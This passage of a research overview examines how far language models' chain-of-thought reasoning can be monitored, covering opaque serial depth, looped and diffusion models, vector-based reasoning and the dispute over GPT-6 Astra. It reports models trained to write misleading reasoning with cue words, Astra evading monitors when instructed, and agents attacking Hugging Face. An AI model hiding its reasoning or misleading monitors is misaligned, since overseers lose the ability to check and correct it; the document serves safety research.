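Another drawback was that training for checkable solutions improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other learns to rewrite the first model's solutions so that a weaker checker can follow them, while keeping the same answer.

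A rewritten solution may be correct and easy to check without being the reasoning that produced the answer, just as OpenAI's Lean code differs from its Navier–Stokes paper. This does not matter to someone who only wants the answer to a mathematics problem, but judging whether a model is honest requires evidence about the original computation. A chain of thought provides that evidence only if the model does the important part of its reasoning in writing.

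## How much a model can reason without writing it down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that current models can't solve hard enough problems entirely in their activations and have to write down some of their reasoning. About 40 researchers wrote the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Their argument concerns the transformer, the layered, attention-based design that nearly all leading language models use. In a transformer, a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. The model therefore has to write down intermediate results when a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass through the layers allows.

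Korbak and colleagues also claim that people can usually understand what the model writes. They expect this because models first learn to predict human text, and so learn to use words roughly as people do. The architecture doesn't guarantee it, since a model could use familiar words as a private code.

A model may also write out its reasoning when it doesn't need to. For example, a model that can multiply two numbers in its activations may still show the working out of habit learned in training. This helps anyone monitoring the text, but a habit is easier to lose than a need, and training that rewards shorter answers could remove it. Even when a problem requires writing, a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations. Korbak and colleagues also accept that some harmful acts may need little reasoning.

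### Problems that need many steps in sequence

Complexity theorists study how much of a computation can be done in parallel by describing it as a circuit. A circuit is made of simple operations, called gates, that take their inputs from earlier gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would determine how long the computation took, and adding more hardware would not speed it up.

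Someone who adds 1,024 numbers on a calculator does 1,023 additions one after another. A circuit can add the numbers in pairs, all at the same time, leaving 512 sums. It can then add those in pairs, and so on, reaching the total in ten rounds. Adding n numbers this way takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up to a whole number.

Even a problem that looks completely serial may have a shortcut. In the puzzle of the 500 boxes, suppose a different person holds the card from each box, and the last box's card names that same box. In each round, everyone looks up the card from the box named on their own card and copies the name on it onto their own. Each card names the box two steps ahead after one round and four steps ahead after two. Nine rounds are enough to cover 512 steps, so every card then names the last box. A model that had learned this method could find the last box in a few dozen layers, which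 would be too few to follow the cards one at a time.

Many theorists believe that some problems have no such shortcut. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning when each action has uncertain results that affect later choices. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of low depth and reasonable size solves this problem in general. But nobody has proved these conjectures, and they describe how depth must grow as problems get larger, so they don't show that a particular model will fail on a particular problem.

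In one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what shallow circuits can. Depending on the assumptions, the depth of those circuits either stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds little or no depth, even though a problem twice as long may need twice as many steps. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit because each token written adds another pass. Theorists have proved that a transformer with a chain of thought is strictly more powerful than one without.

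### How to calculate opaque serial depth

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this argument to define a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest run of sequential steps between two points that people can read. They measure length by circuit depth, which depends on the function a network computes and not on how someone wrote the program. Counting layers would be simpler, but it is unclear what counts as a layer. An attention layer does more in sequence than a plain multiplication by weights, and developers of a new design might divide it into layers differently.

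They allow two kinds of gate:

- an operation on two numbers that can be grouped in any order, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of the two;
- a function of one number made up of smooth pieces, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Each gate adds 1 to the depth, provided that the network stores its numbers with a fixed precision. If f is the function that the network computes, then

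Depth(f) = the minimum over circuits C for f of (the longest path in C)

The number of gates in a circuit may grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the researchers use the network's own operations to calculate an upper bound on that circuit's depth. The search starts at a readable point, such as an output token, and works backwards along every route that contributed to it, stopping on each route when it reaches another readable point, such as an input token. It adds up the depth along each route and keeps the largest total. Summing n numbers increases the depth by log₂ n, rounded up, because the gates can add only two numbers at a time.

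Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the single input by a weight and applies the zero rule, for a depth of 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second, each unit does four multiplications in parallel, adds the four results in two rounds and applies the zero rule, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
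- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network performs 47 operations. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer, it would perform about 2.1 million operations, but the depth would rise only to 2 + 12 + 11 = 25.

Nine is a loose upper bound on this network's depth. With its weights fixed, the network maps one number to another, and its graph is a line with a few bends. The definition counts any such function as a single gate, so the true depth is 1. A large network might also have a much shallower equivalent that nobody has found.

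Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat every token from a standard transformer as readable. In the earlier example, a model with 100 layers and a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens had a million layers in sequence, but only 100 of them lie between one token and the next. They want AI systems to have this combination of high serial depth and low opaque serial depth.

They calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, where T is the number of tokens in the text.

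| Model | Parameters | Formula | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of its text adds only 20 steps. The researchers published a program that calculates such bounds in seconds, though its results for Gemma 3 are 27 to 29 percent higher than their hand calculations.

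### How a model's design changes its depth

The growth formulas show which design changes would matter most. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the number of activations per token, T the number of tokens and C the number of steps in a hidden chain of thought. The last column uses L = 100, D = 8,192, T = 131,072 and C = 10,000. Because the formulas omit constant factors, only the rough ratios between the results in that column are meaningful.

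| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | L × (log T + log D) | 3,000 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1.7 million |
| Transformer with a latent chain of thought | L × C × (log T + log D) | 30 million |
| Persistent memory that people can't read | no limit | no limit |

A recurrent network passes activations sideways from each token to the next instead of using attention. With L layers and T tokens, an unreadable path through it can go up at most L times and sideways at most T times, so its maximum length is L + T. With a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final activations back into the first layer, so a path can climb through all L layers again at each of T steps, and the maximum becomes L × T. If a model can also store activations, retrieve them in a later conversation, process them further and store the result,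 the hidden computation can go on indefinitely.

The results depend heavily on what counts as readable. If people could reliably interpret the activations that a latent chain passes along, each step would count as a readable point and the depth would fall to that of a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to test whether people, or in practice other language models, can use its contents to answer questions about the computation. The other is to consider whether training gave the model a reason to use that point as people use language.

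### Redwood Research's version

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, chose a specific version of the second approach. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which wants companies to report the depth of their models. They count a point as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
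- Developers have not added outputs without a human meaning, such as invented tokens or raw activations.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the outputs as some other kind of data.

The last condition is needed because a company could otherwise encode a model's activations as paragraphs of ordinary words and decode them before the next step. The result would look like text, but the words would only carry the activations. Training also must not pass fine adjustments from later computation back through a readable point, as it does between layers, because these adjustments could give the output a use unrelated to its ordinary meaning.

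A company can calculate the depth from a model's planned architecture, training method and use before it pays for training. It can't know in advance how clear the model's chains of thought will be, so Redwood's measure ignores ordinary later training, even if that training makes the text hard to understand. But the measure does give a high depth to text generators such as Google's DiffusionGemma, which pass activations as well as words between successive drafts.

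Sheffield and colleagues also allow any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single gate, with a limit of 10²⁶ gates. One gate can then multiply two activations by fixed weights, add them and replace a negative result with zero. For Gemma 3 1B, they count 22 layers that look back over at most 512 tokens, four that look at the whole text, and the final choice of a token:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

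This bound is less than half the earlier one of 4,490 for the same model, so people can compare figures only if they calculate them the same way. For models with secret designs, Redwood suggests reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

For a standard transformer, the depth is approximately

L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. GPT-3, with 96 layers, 12,288 activations per token and a maximum text of 2,048 tokens, comes out at 96 × (56 + 11 + 17), or about 8,100. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000, six years after GPT-3. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

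Across open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many parameters is about twice as deep. Sheffield and colleagues combine this with the usual advice that parameters should grow with the square root of training computation, which has increased about fivefold a year. Depth would then grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and double every three to four years. Running activations through the same layers twice would double depth immediately.

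Two recent Chinese models depart from the trend, for different reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales a small table of 16 numbers, which adds 100 steps twice in each of its 61 layers, or 12,200 in total. These steps use no learned parameters and can't contain hidden planning, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 is deeper because it uses a different form of attention that carries information from token to token, and they consider this somewhat concerning.

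### What models solve without written reasoning

Depth limits what a model could do between tokens. To find out what models actually do there, researchers tell them to answer immediately. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models ten solved examples and then new problems to answer without any working. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers, and another was to evaluate an expression with five to seven nested arithmetic operations. These are some of the scores, in percent:

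| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 99.3 |

The researchers warn against treating the table as a ranking, because they accessed the models through outside services whose settings they couldn't control. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, scored 90.6 percent on multiplication when they ran it themselves. Even so, the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is too large to dismiss. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documents, describes another large improvement with GPT-6 Astra.

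Few people could do either task in their heads, but a task can be hard for people without requiring many sequential steps. To multiply two four-digit numbers, a network can compute the 16 single-digit products simultaneously and then add them in a few rounds. Such tests show that models can do in one pass what a person would need paper for, but not that they can reason through a long sequence of steps.

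Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, designed a task that let them control the number of sequential steps. The model receives a list of links that form a star, with several branches of equal length leading out from a centre. It must name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target. The branches all look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole route between the target and the centre. With five branches, a random guess is right one time in five.

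The researchers trained each model on branches of a single length and told it only whether its final answer was right. A small transformer with eight layers learned to handle three steps, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could prompt with examples but not train, managed seven. These figures are generous, because a model passed if it reliably beat chance by even a small margin. When trained to write out the steps instead, the models solved branches of 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

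Large models have dozens of layers, so following even one link per layer would take them well beyond seven steps. The doubling method from the boxes could cover 20 steps in five rounds. Other researchers trained small transformers on a mixture of short and long problems and got at least 15 steps in a single pass. Models that Xu and colleagues trained on five steps could handle up to eight, although they never learned eight-step problems directly. So the main obstacle seems to be finding a method when a partly correct one earns no credit in training. This supports Korbak and colleagues' argument for models trained in the usual way, but a developer who deliberately taught a model to plan in its activations might get much further.

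Mathematics problems provide similar evidence. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes tests in 11 languages in which researchers cut off a model's written reasoning at different points and asked for its answer. Models often had the right answer to school problems before they had written any reasoning, but this was largely undetectable on competition problems. The written reasoning may therefore describe an answer the model already has when a problem is easy, but help the model find the answer when the problem is hard.

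*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's coming tokens could be predicted from its activations. For the next two steps, the right token was among the five best guesses more than half the time. The predictions extended further ahead only in tasks with a regular pattern, so most models in these tests did not appear to have worked out the whole chain of reasoning before they started writing.

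Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may perform below its ability when it has to answer without written reasoning, but that heavy training for the test could give it new abilities. All these experiments also use small, artificial problems, and success is easier to define for a star of links than for planning a research project or a cyberattack.

### Parallel reasoning that depth does not measure

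A model's opaque serial depth is almost no indication of how much it computes in parallel. Two-input gates can combine 50 variables in six rounds, because six rounds are enough for up to 2⁶, or 64. Participants in the study by Halford and colleagues could not interpret an interaction among five variables, but a model could combine 50 in a single layer. Low depth limits how many steps in a row a model can take before it has to write, but people may still be unable to follow each step.

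Baherwani and colleagues found that some models benefit from extra width, meaning more computation in parallel. They put the numbers from 1 to 100 between each question and its answer, which adds no information about the problem. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 71.8 to 81.8 percent on multiplication and from 45.8 to 57 percent on nested arithmetic. The numbers give the model about 100 more columns of activations, but they hardly change the depth of the computation because the path to the answer still goes through each layer only once.

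Not every model improved, and extra computation may not explain the whole gain. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, the benefit remained when the researchers prevented the added tokens from using the question, so the model could not have been using those tokens to work on it. But in another experiment, a probe predicted the correct answer better from the activations at the added tokens than it did without them. A monitor that reads activations might therefore detect some computation that does not appear in the text.

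Width matters even more when many models work together. If a thousand agents exchanged activations instead of words, they could do about a thousand times as much hidden computation as one agent, while the longest path might hardly change. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also measuring the total number of arithmetic operations possible between readable tokens in such systems.

### Written reasoning that people cannot read

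A model can have low opaque serial depth and still write text that nobody understands, a risk Korbak and colleagues warned of in 2025. Developers used to train models mostly on text that people had written or rated, but they increasingly train them by rewarding correct answers, regardless of how the model words its reasoning. In earlier experiments, language models trained only on results drifted away from readable English.

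DeepSeek's early reasoning model, which mixed languages within a chain of thought, is a mild example of hard-to-read reasoning. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra* shows a more extreme example, a message from one copy of Astra to another with words run together and barely legible sentence fragments. This is one user's observation of a single message, so it doesn't show how common such text is or whether Astra's private reasoning looks the same.

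A model's written reasoning can also be fluent but misleading. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for solving mathematics problems while writing reasoning that led a less trained copy of the model to the wrong answer. The trained model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and continue with false reasoning. It then used the cue word to go back to its first answer, though a reader would have taken that word as a sign that the model had changed its mind.

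The researchers deliberately trained for this result, and other tests are more reassuring. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models struggled to do a task that required a chain of thought while also hiding what they were doing from a monitor. OpenAI reports that Astra could evade its monitors when instructed to, but that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. This suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

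Researchers can track readability by having another language model score the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring legibility (how easily a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (how much of the reasoning needed for the answer the text contains). This is inexpensive, but a language model may understand text that people can't, and even clear, complete reasoning may not be what the model used to reach its answer.

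Paraphrasing is a more demanding test. If someone rewords each part of a chain of thought and the model does just as well with the new version, it probably wasn't relying on a code hidden in the choice of words. Sheffield and colleagues cite evidence that rewording moderately reduces performance, but part of the drop may have other causes, such as the loss of words that express doubt. The test could also miss a model that used a code only on rare, important occasions.

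They considered making legible text a condition of low depth but decided against it because that would give companies a reason to train their models to write clean English. A model might learn to do that without writing down what it was computing.

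## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

A standard transformer feeds only its written tokens back into its bottom layer. Several newer designs also feed back activations in the form of a vector, or list of numbers, which lets the model take more steps between one readable word and the next. Researchers call this multi-step reasoning latent reasoning, or neuralese. Some designs add only a few hidden steps before each word, while others drop the words altogether.

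### Running the same layers several times

The mildest change is recurrent depth, the reuse of layers that defines a looped model, or looped transformer. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example with four layers. After layer 3 the activations go back to layer 2, and they pass through layers 2 and 3 three times in all before moving on to layer 4:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The model has four layers of parameters but does eight layers of processing. If it has L layers and runs k of them r times, its depth is

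L + k(r − 1)

which here gives 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. An ordinary model with eight layers would be just as deep, so a few loops hide no more sequential work than a somewhat taller model would. Many loops are a different matter. A model that ran 80 of its 100 layers ten times would have a depth of 820.

Developers have reasons to stop well short of that. Running a set of layers again takes as much computation as adding the same number of new layers, so with a fixed amount of computation, a model that loops more can write fewer tokens. Looping also reuses the same parameters, so it doesn't add room for more knowledge as new layers would.

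*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes an early large looped model that Geiping and colleagues trained in 2025. The model had 3.5 billion parameters, and users could increase the number of loops after training. The paper also cites experiments in which a shallow looped model nearly matched an unlooped model of the same total depth on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

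In theory, loops could replace much of a written chain of thought. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which each written token summarises many consecutive steps, so a model that uses more loops needs fewer tokens. If one token covered 20 steps, a 1,000-step calculation would leave only 50 tokens for people to read. According to the paper, a model may have trouble learning this because ordinary training rewards it for predicting the next token and gives it no guidance on the steps in between.

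### Drafting a whole passage at once

Text diffusion models write a passage by revising all of it repeatedly, instead of adding one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) describes how Google's version works. The model starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens. At each step, it reads the whole canvas and calculates probabilities for the token at every position, using the tokens after that position as well as those before it. Where one token is much more likely than the alternatives, the software keeps it. The software fills the other positions with new random tokens and runs the model again. This can take up to 48 steps, though 12 to 16 are usually enough. The finished canvas becomes ordinary text, and the model starts on the next canvas.

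Each position also passes a vector to the next step. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the vectors that stand for the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model has just calculated, the vector is based on the weighted average

s = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

For example, if a position is 60 percent "cat" and 40 percent "dog", the next step receives a mixture of both, although the canvas can hold only one. The model can therefore keep several options open through many steps, and readers of only the final text won't see them.

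### Sending a vector back with every word

A token carries far less information than the activations that produced it. A vector of 12,288 activations, stored in 16 bits each, can hold 196,608 bits, compared with about 17 for a token. A model won't use all that capacity, but it does lose information when it has to choose a word. If the top layer gives "left" a probability of 51 percent and "right" 49 percent, and the software picks "left", the bottom layer has no sign at the next step that "right" was almost as likely.

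Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, remove this restriction. Their model still writes a token at every step, but it combines the token's vector e with the top layer's vector h from the previous step and uses the result as its next input:

input = (W₁h) × σ(W₂e)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The multiplication scales each number in the vector separately, so the token acts like a row of volume controls. This adds less than 1 percent to the computation needed to produce a token.

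Training is harder because each input depends on the previous output, and processing a text one token at a time would be very slow. The researchers instead ran the whole text through the model two or three times, moving the vectors forward one position after each run. For their larger models, they did this only in the last quarter of training. Their best model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens and then trained further to follow instructions, solved 73.1 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. Standard models scored 68.4 percent after the same number of tokens and 70.1 percent after a trillion. The repeated runs took about 1.5 times as much computation, which accounts for part of the advantage.

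The model also often wrote shorter solutions when the researchers gave it no examples to copy. One would expect this if the vectors carried results that the model would otherwise have had to write down. The effect was weaker after the model trained on worked solutions, possibly because standard models had written those solutions in the usual wordy style.

Wang and colleagues point out that their design doesn't make the whole computation any deeper. But how well a person can follow the reasoning depends on how many layers a result can pass through before it is put into words, and in a full-bandwidth model a result can stay a vector from the first token to the last. In the earlier example of 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, the longest unreadable path grows from 100 layers to a million. People still have 10,000 tokens to read, but the text no longer has to contain the intermediate results.

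An auditor who had kept only the text could later recover the vectors by running it through the model, though still without knowing what they meant. Wang and colleagues ran four written solutions through the model three times and compared the resulting activations with the original ones. They differed by about 1.2 percent, and the model's first choice for the next token was the same at 99.88 percent of positions.

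Other researchers have already built on this design. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also returns the outputs of individual operations within the layers, and *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) examines the trade-off between the benefit of the extra training runs and the compute they require. The method adds so little computation when the model is in use that companies may want to use it if it works as well in large models.

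### Reasoning with no words at all

In 2024 Hao and colleagues proposed COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought". While reasoning, a model that uses it feeds the vector from its top layer straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. After a set number of steps, a special token switches the model to answering in words. A reader sees the question and the answer but none of the reasoning between them.

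COCONUT models learn from written chains of thought. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained one in stages in *Reasoning by Superposition*. In the first stage, the model produces one vector and then has to name the first step of the written solution. In the second, it produces two vectors and then has to name the second step. The stages continue this way until the model works through the whole problem in vectors and writes only the answer.

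### Many paths in one vector

A single hidden step can do a great deal in parallel. Zhu and colleagues show this with a simple kind of problem, in which the model has to say which of two places can be reached from a starting point. Suppose a town has these one-way streets:

- A → B and A → C
- B → D and B → E
- C → F
- F → G
- X → Y

A driver starts at A. Can she get to G or to Y?

The model represents each place by its own vector, all at right angles to one another, so they remain distinguishable when added together. It begins with the vector for A. At each step it adds the vectors for every place that one more street leads to, then scales the sum to length 1. If the sum contains n places, each has a weight of 1/√n.

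| Step | Places in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | 0.38 |

To answer, the model compares the final vector with those for G and Y. G has a weight of 0.38 and Y has none, so the answer is G.

Two layers are enough for this. The first copies the start and end of each street into one place. The second uses attention to find the streets whose start is already in the vector and adds their ends to it. A final operation removes weights close to zero and makes the rest equal.

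A written search that follows one route at a time might go from A to B and D, back to B, on to E, back through B to A, and then to C, F and G. That takes nine moves, while the vectors take three steps. A lucky first choice would reduce the written search to three moves too, but the model can't count on one. The gap grows quickly with the size of the map. If every place leads to two new ones for ten levels, there are 2,047 places, and the vector covers them all in ten steps. The best proven method using written tokens takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of places, which here is about 4.2 million, give or take a constant factor. Nobody has proved that writing needs that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question open.

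Their theorem says that a two-layer transformer exists that always gives the right answer, under these conditions:

- The number of places and the length of the input stay below fixed limits. The same parameters then work for every map.
- Each place has its own token, and the vectors for all tokens are at right angles.
- The driver can reach exactly one of the two destinations.
- The model takes at least as many steps as the map's diameter, which is the number of streets on the shortest route between the two places that are farthest apart.

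To meet the second condition, the construction needs at least three activations for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would therefore need 150,000 activations, about 12 times as many as GPT-3 has. Zhu and colleagues suggest that vectors at nearly right angles would work in practice and need fewer activations.

They then trained a two-layer model on problems that take three or four steps, where guessing would be right half the time. With vectors, the model was almost always right. With a written chain of thought, a model of the same size was right about 75 percent of the time, and one with 12 layers 83 percent. The trained vectors were more similar to the vectors for reachable places than to those for other places, as the theorem would suggest. They also included wrong turns, although training had shown the model only correct routes. But the weights were less even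 than in the table and favoured places on the correct route.

Large models may not hold several candidate answers in one vector. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found signs of such mixtures only in models that had learned to reason in vectors from the beginning. When the researchers adapted an ordinary language model, the mixture either collapsed into one candidate or never appeared, and the model used shortcuts instead. The paper suggests that learning to predict words makes a model tend to settle on one token. In the models trained from scratch, success depended more on the width of the vectors than on the number of layers. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains why training can produce such mixtures, but only for a simplified two-layer model.

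The town example also shows that a broad search can be readable. After two steps, the vector holds six places, which is more than most people can keep in mind, but anyone who knows the vector for each place can check for them one at a time and write down those they find. This would be much harder if the vector held half-finished arguments and nobody had a list of arguments to check for.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

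Until September 2026, latent reasoning appeared mainly in research papers. On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which the company released two days later. Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) says the report relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

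OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and would share more about the architecture later. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post. Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to Kahn (2026) in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

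If the figure is right, it is fairly reassuring about Astra itself. Sheffield and colleagues estimated that scaling alone would double a model's depth every three to four years, and Astra came three and a half years after GPT-4. OpenAI would therefore have used loops to reach roughly the depth an ordinary model might have had by now. But outsiders can't check the figure because OpenAI hasn't published how many layers either model has.

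Many critics worried less about Astra than about what would follow it. Several told Kahn that OpenAI might make the technique normal, and that other companies would copy it and take it further until nobody could read the reasoning at all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. These objections don't depend on Astra's exact depth. Adding another loop is a much smaller decision than adding the first, and there is no obvious depth at which to stop.

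OpenAI said that Astra was harder to monitor. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. The Stack quotes a stronger phrase from OpenAI's more detailed system card, "a substantial decrease" in monitorability.

OpenAI doesn't attribute the drop to the architecture. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, now works there, and he says the cause is a jump in intelligence. He rules out both architectural changes and direct training on the chain of thought. Pachocki, another author of that paper according to Gizmodo, also expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions OpenAI's explanation because the decline was larger than earlier trends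 would suggest. It also notes that OpenAI's own research in March found that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, made models worse at controlling their chains of thought, whereas Astra's control improved during that training. The commentary suggests several possible causes, including recurrent depth and training data that describes how companies monitor their models. To separate them, OpenAI would need to compare two models that differ only in whether they loop.

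The use of recurrent depth is therefore well supported but not documented. The evidence is an anonymous source, OpenAI's failure to deny it, and the remarks about limiting it. Kahn treats it as established, but Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still referred to "architecture rumors" on 9 September. OpenAI has confirmed that monitorability fell, but it is disputed whether loops contributed. If Korbak is right, keeping to standard transformers will not preserve readable reasoning.

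### What people can read in DiffusionGemma

The most thorough attempt to read a model's hidden states examined DiffusionGemma, a model with a public design that Google developed from the ordinary Gemma 4 model. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind first compared the two models' opaque serial depth, which is the longest run of steps between points that people can read.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
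|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the states between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes all 48 steps. With the usual 12 to 16, the figure would be about a third as large. In either case, whether humans can understand the reasoning depends almost entirely on whether they can read the vectors between steps.

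To find out, the researchers removed most of what the vectors contained. Each vector is a mixture of token vectors, so they kept only the tokens with a probability above 3 percent and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the others. The model did just as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, including when they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position. On those tasks, at least, the model needed only what a short list of words could express.

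They also checked whether the words were meaningful. They recorded the model's answers to 800 prompts from real users and sorted the tokens it had considered along the way. They counted a token as readable if it matched, or was close in meaning to, a word within ten positions of it in the final text. More than 85 percent of the tokens above the 3 percent threshold were readable, even in the earliest steps. Most were early guesses at the final wording.

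Up to 15 percent of the tokens were unreadable. When the researchers kept the top eight tokens instead, many more were unreadable, especially in late steps, where the model often gives one token nearly all the probability and the other seven may be noise. Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that the unreadable tokens carry hidden reasoning. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3 percent avoids most of this problem, and a developer could always run the model that way.

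Being able to read each state is not the same as being able to follow how one leads to the next. A canvas of 256 positions that goes through 16 steps has 4,096 sets of guesses, and any of them may have influenced any position in the step after. Engels and colleagues found several cases in which the final text gave a misleading picture of how the model had reached it:

- They asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. At the third step the model was divided between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and at the fourth it favoured 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. In the finished text, the answer comes before the reasoning that corrected it.
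- They asked for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it. The digit was a necessary step, but it doesn't appear in the answer.

Despite this, other models that read only the finished text could monitor DiffusionGemma about as well as they could monitor Gemma 4. For example, they tried to tell whether a change to the question had influenced the answer. The comparison is not a hard test of hidden reasoning, because most of these answers took up many canvases, and only ordinary text passes from one canvas to the next.

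### Reading vectors that are not made of words

Engels and colleagues stress that DiffusionGemma is an unusually favourable case. It turns each vector into a mixture of word vectors before passing it on, which pushes the information towards something people can name. They warn that a different design, or heavy training that rewards only correct answers, could make the vectors much harder to understand.

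Researchers have had some success without that advantage. A system called CODI learns to compress written reasoning into vectors. Researchers have read some of its intermediate steps with a tool called the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into tokens to an earlier vector to show which words it is closest to. When they tested their reading by replacing vectors with others, the model's behaviour changed as expected. But CODI learned by imitating written reasoning, so we would expect words to describe its vectors well. The same tool could fail on a model that had found its own way of solving problems.

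A full-bandwidth transformer falls somewhere in between. The vector it sends back is the one that produces its next token, so people can always convert it into a list of likely next words. But the vector is useful to the model because it can also carry information that the list doesn't show. Researchers could test how much is missing by repeating the DiffusionGemma experiment, replacing each vector with a mixture of its few most likely words. If the model did as well as before, people could read what it passes along. Any drop in performance would show how much the model depends on information that those words leave out.

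## Whether stronger models' concepts move away from human ones

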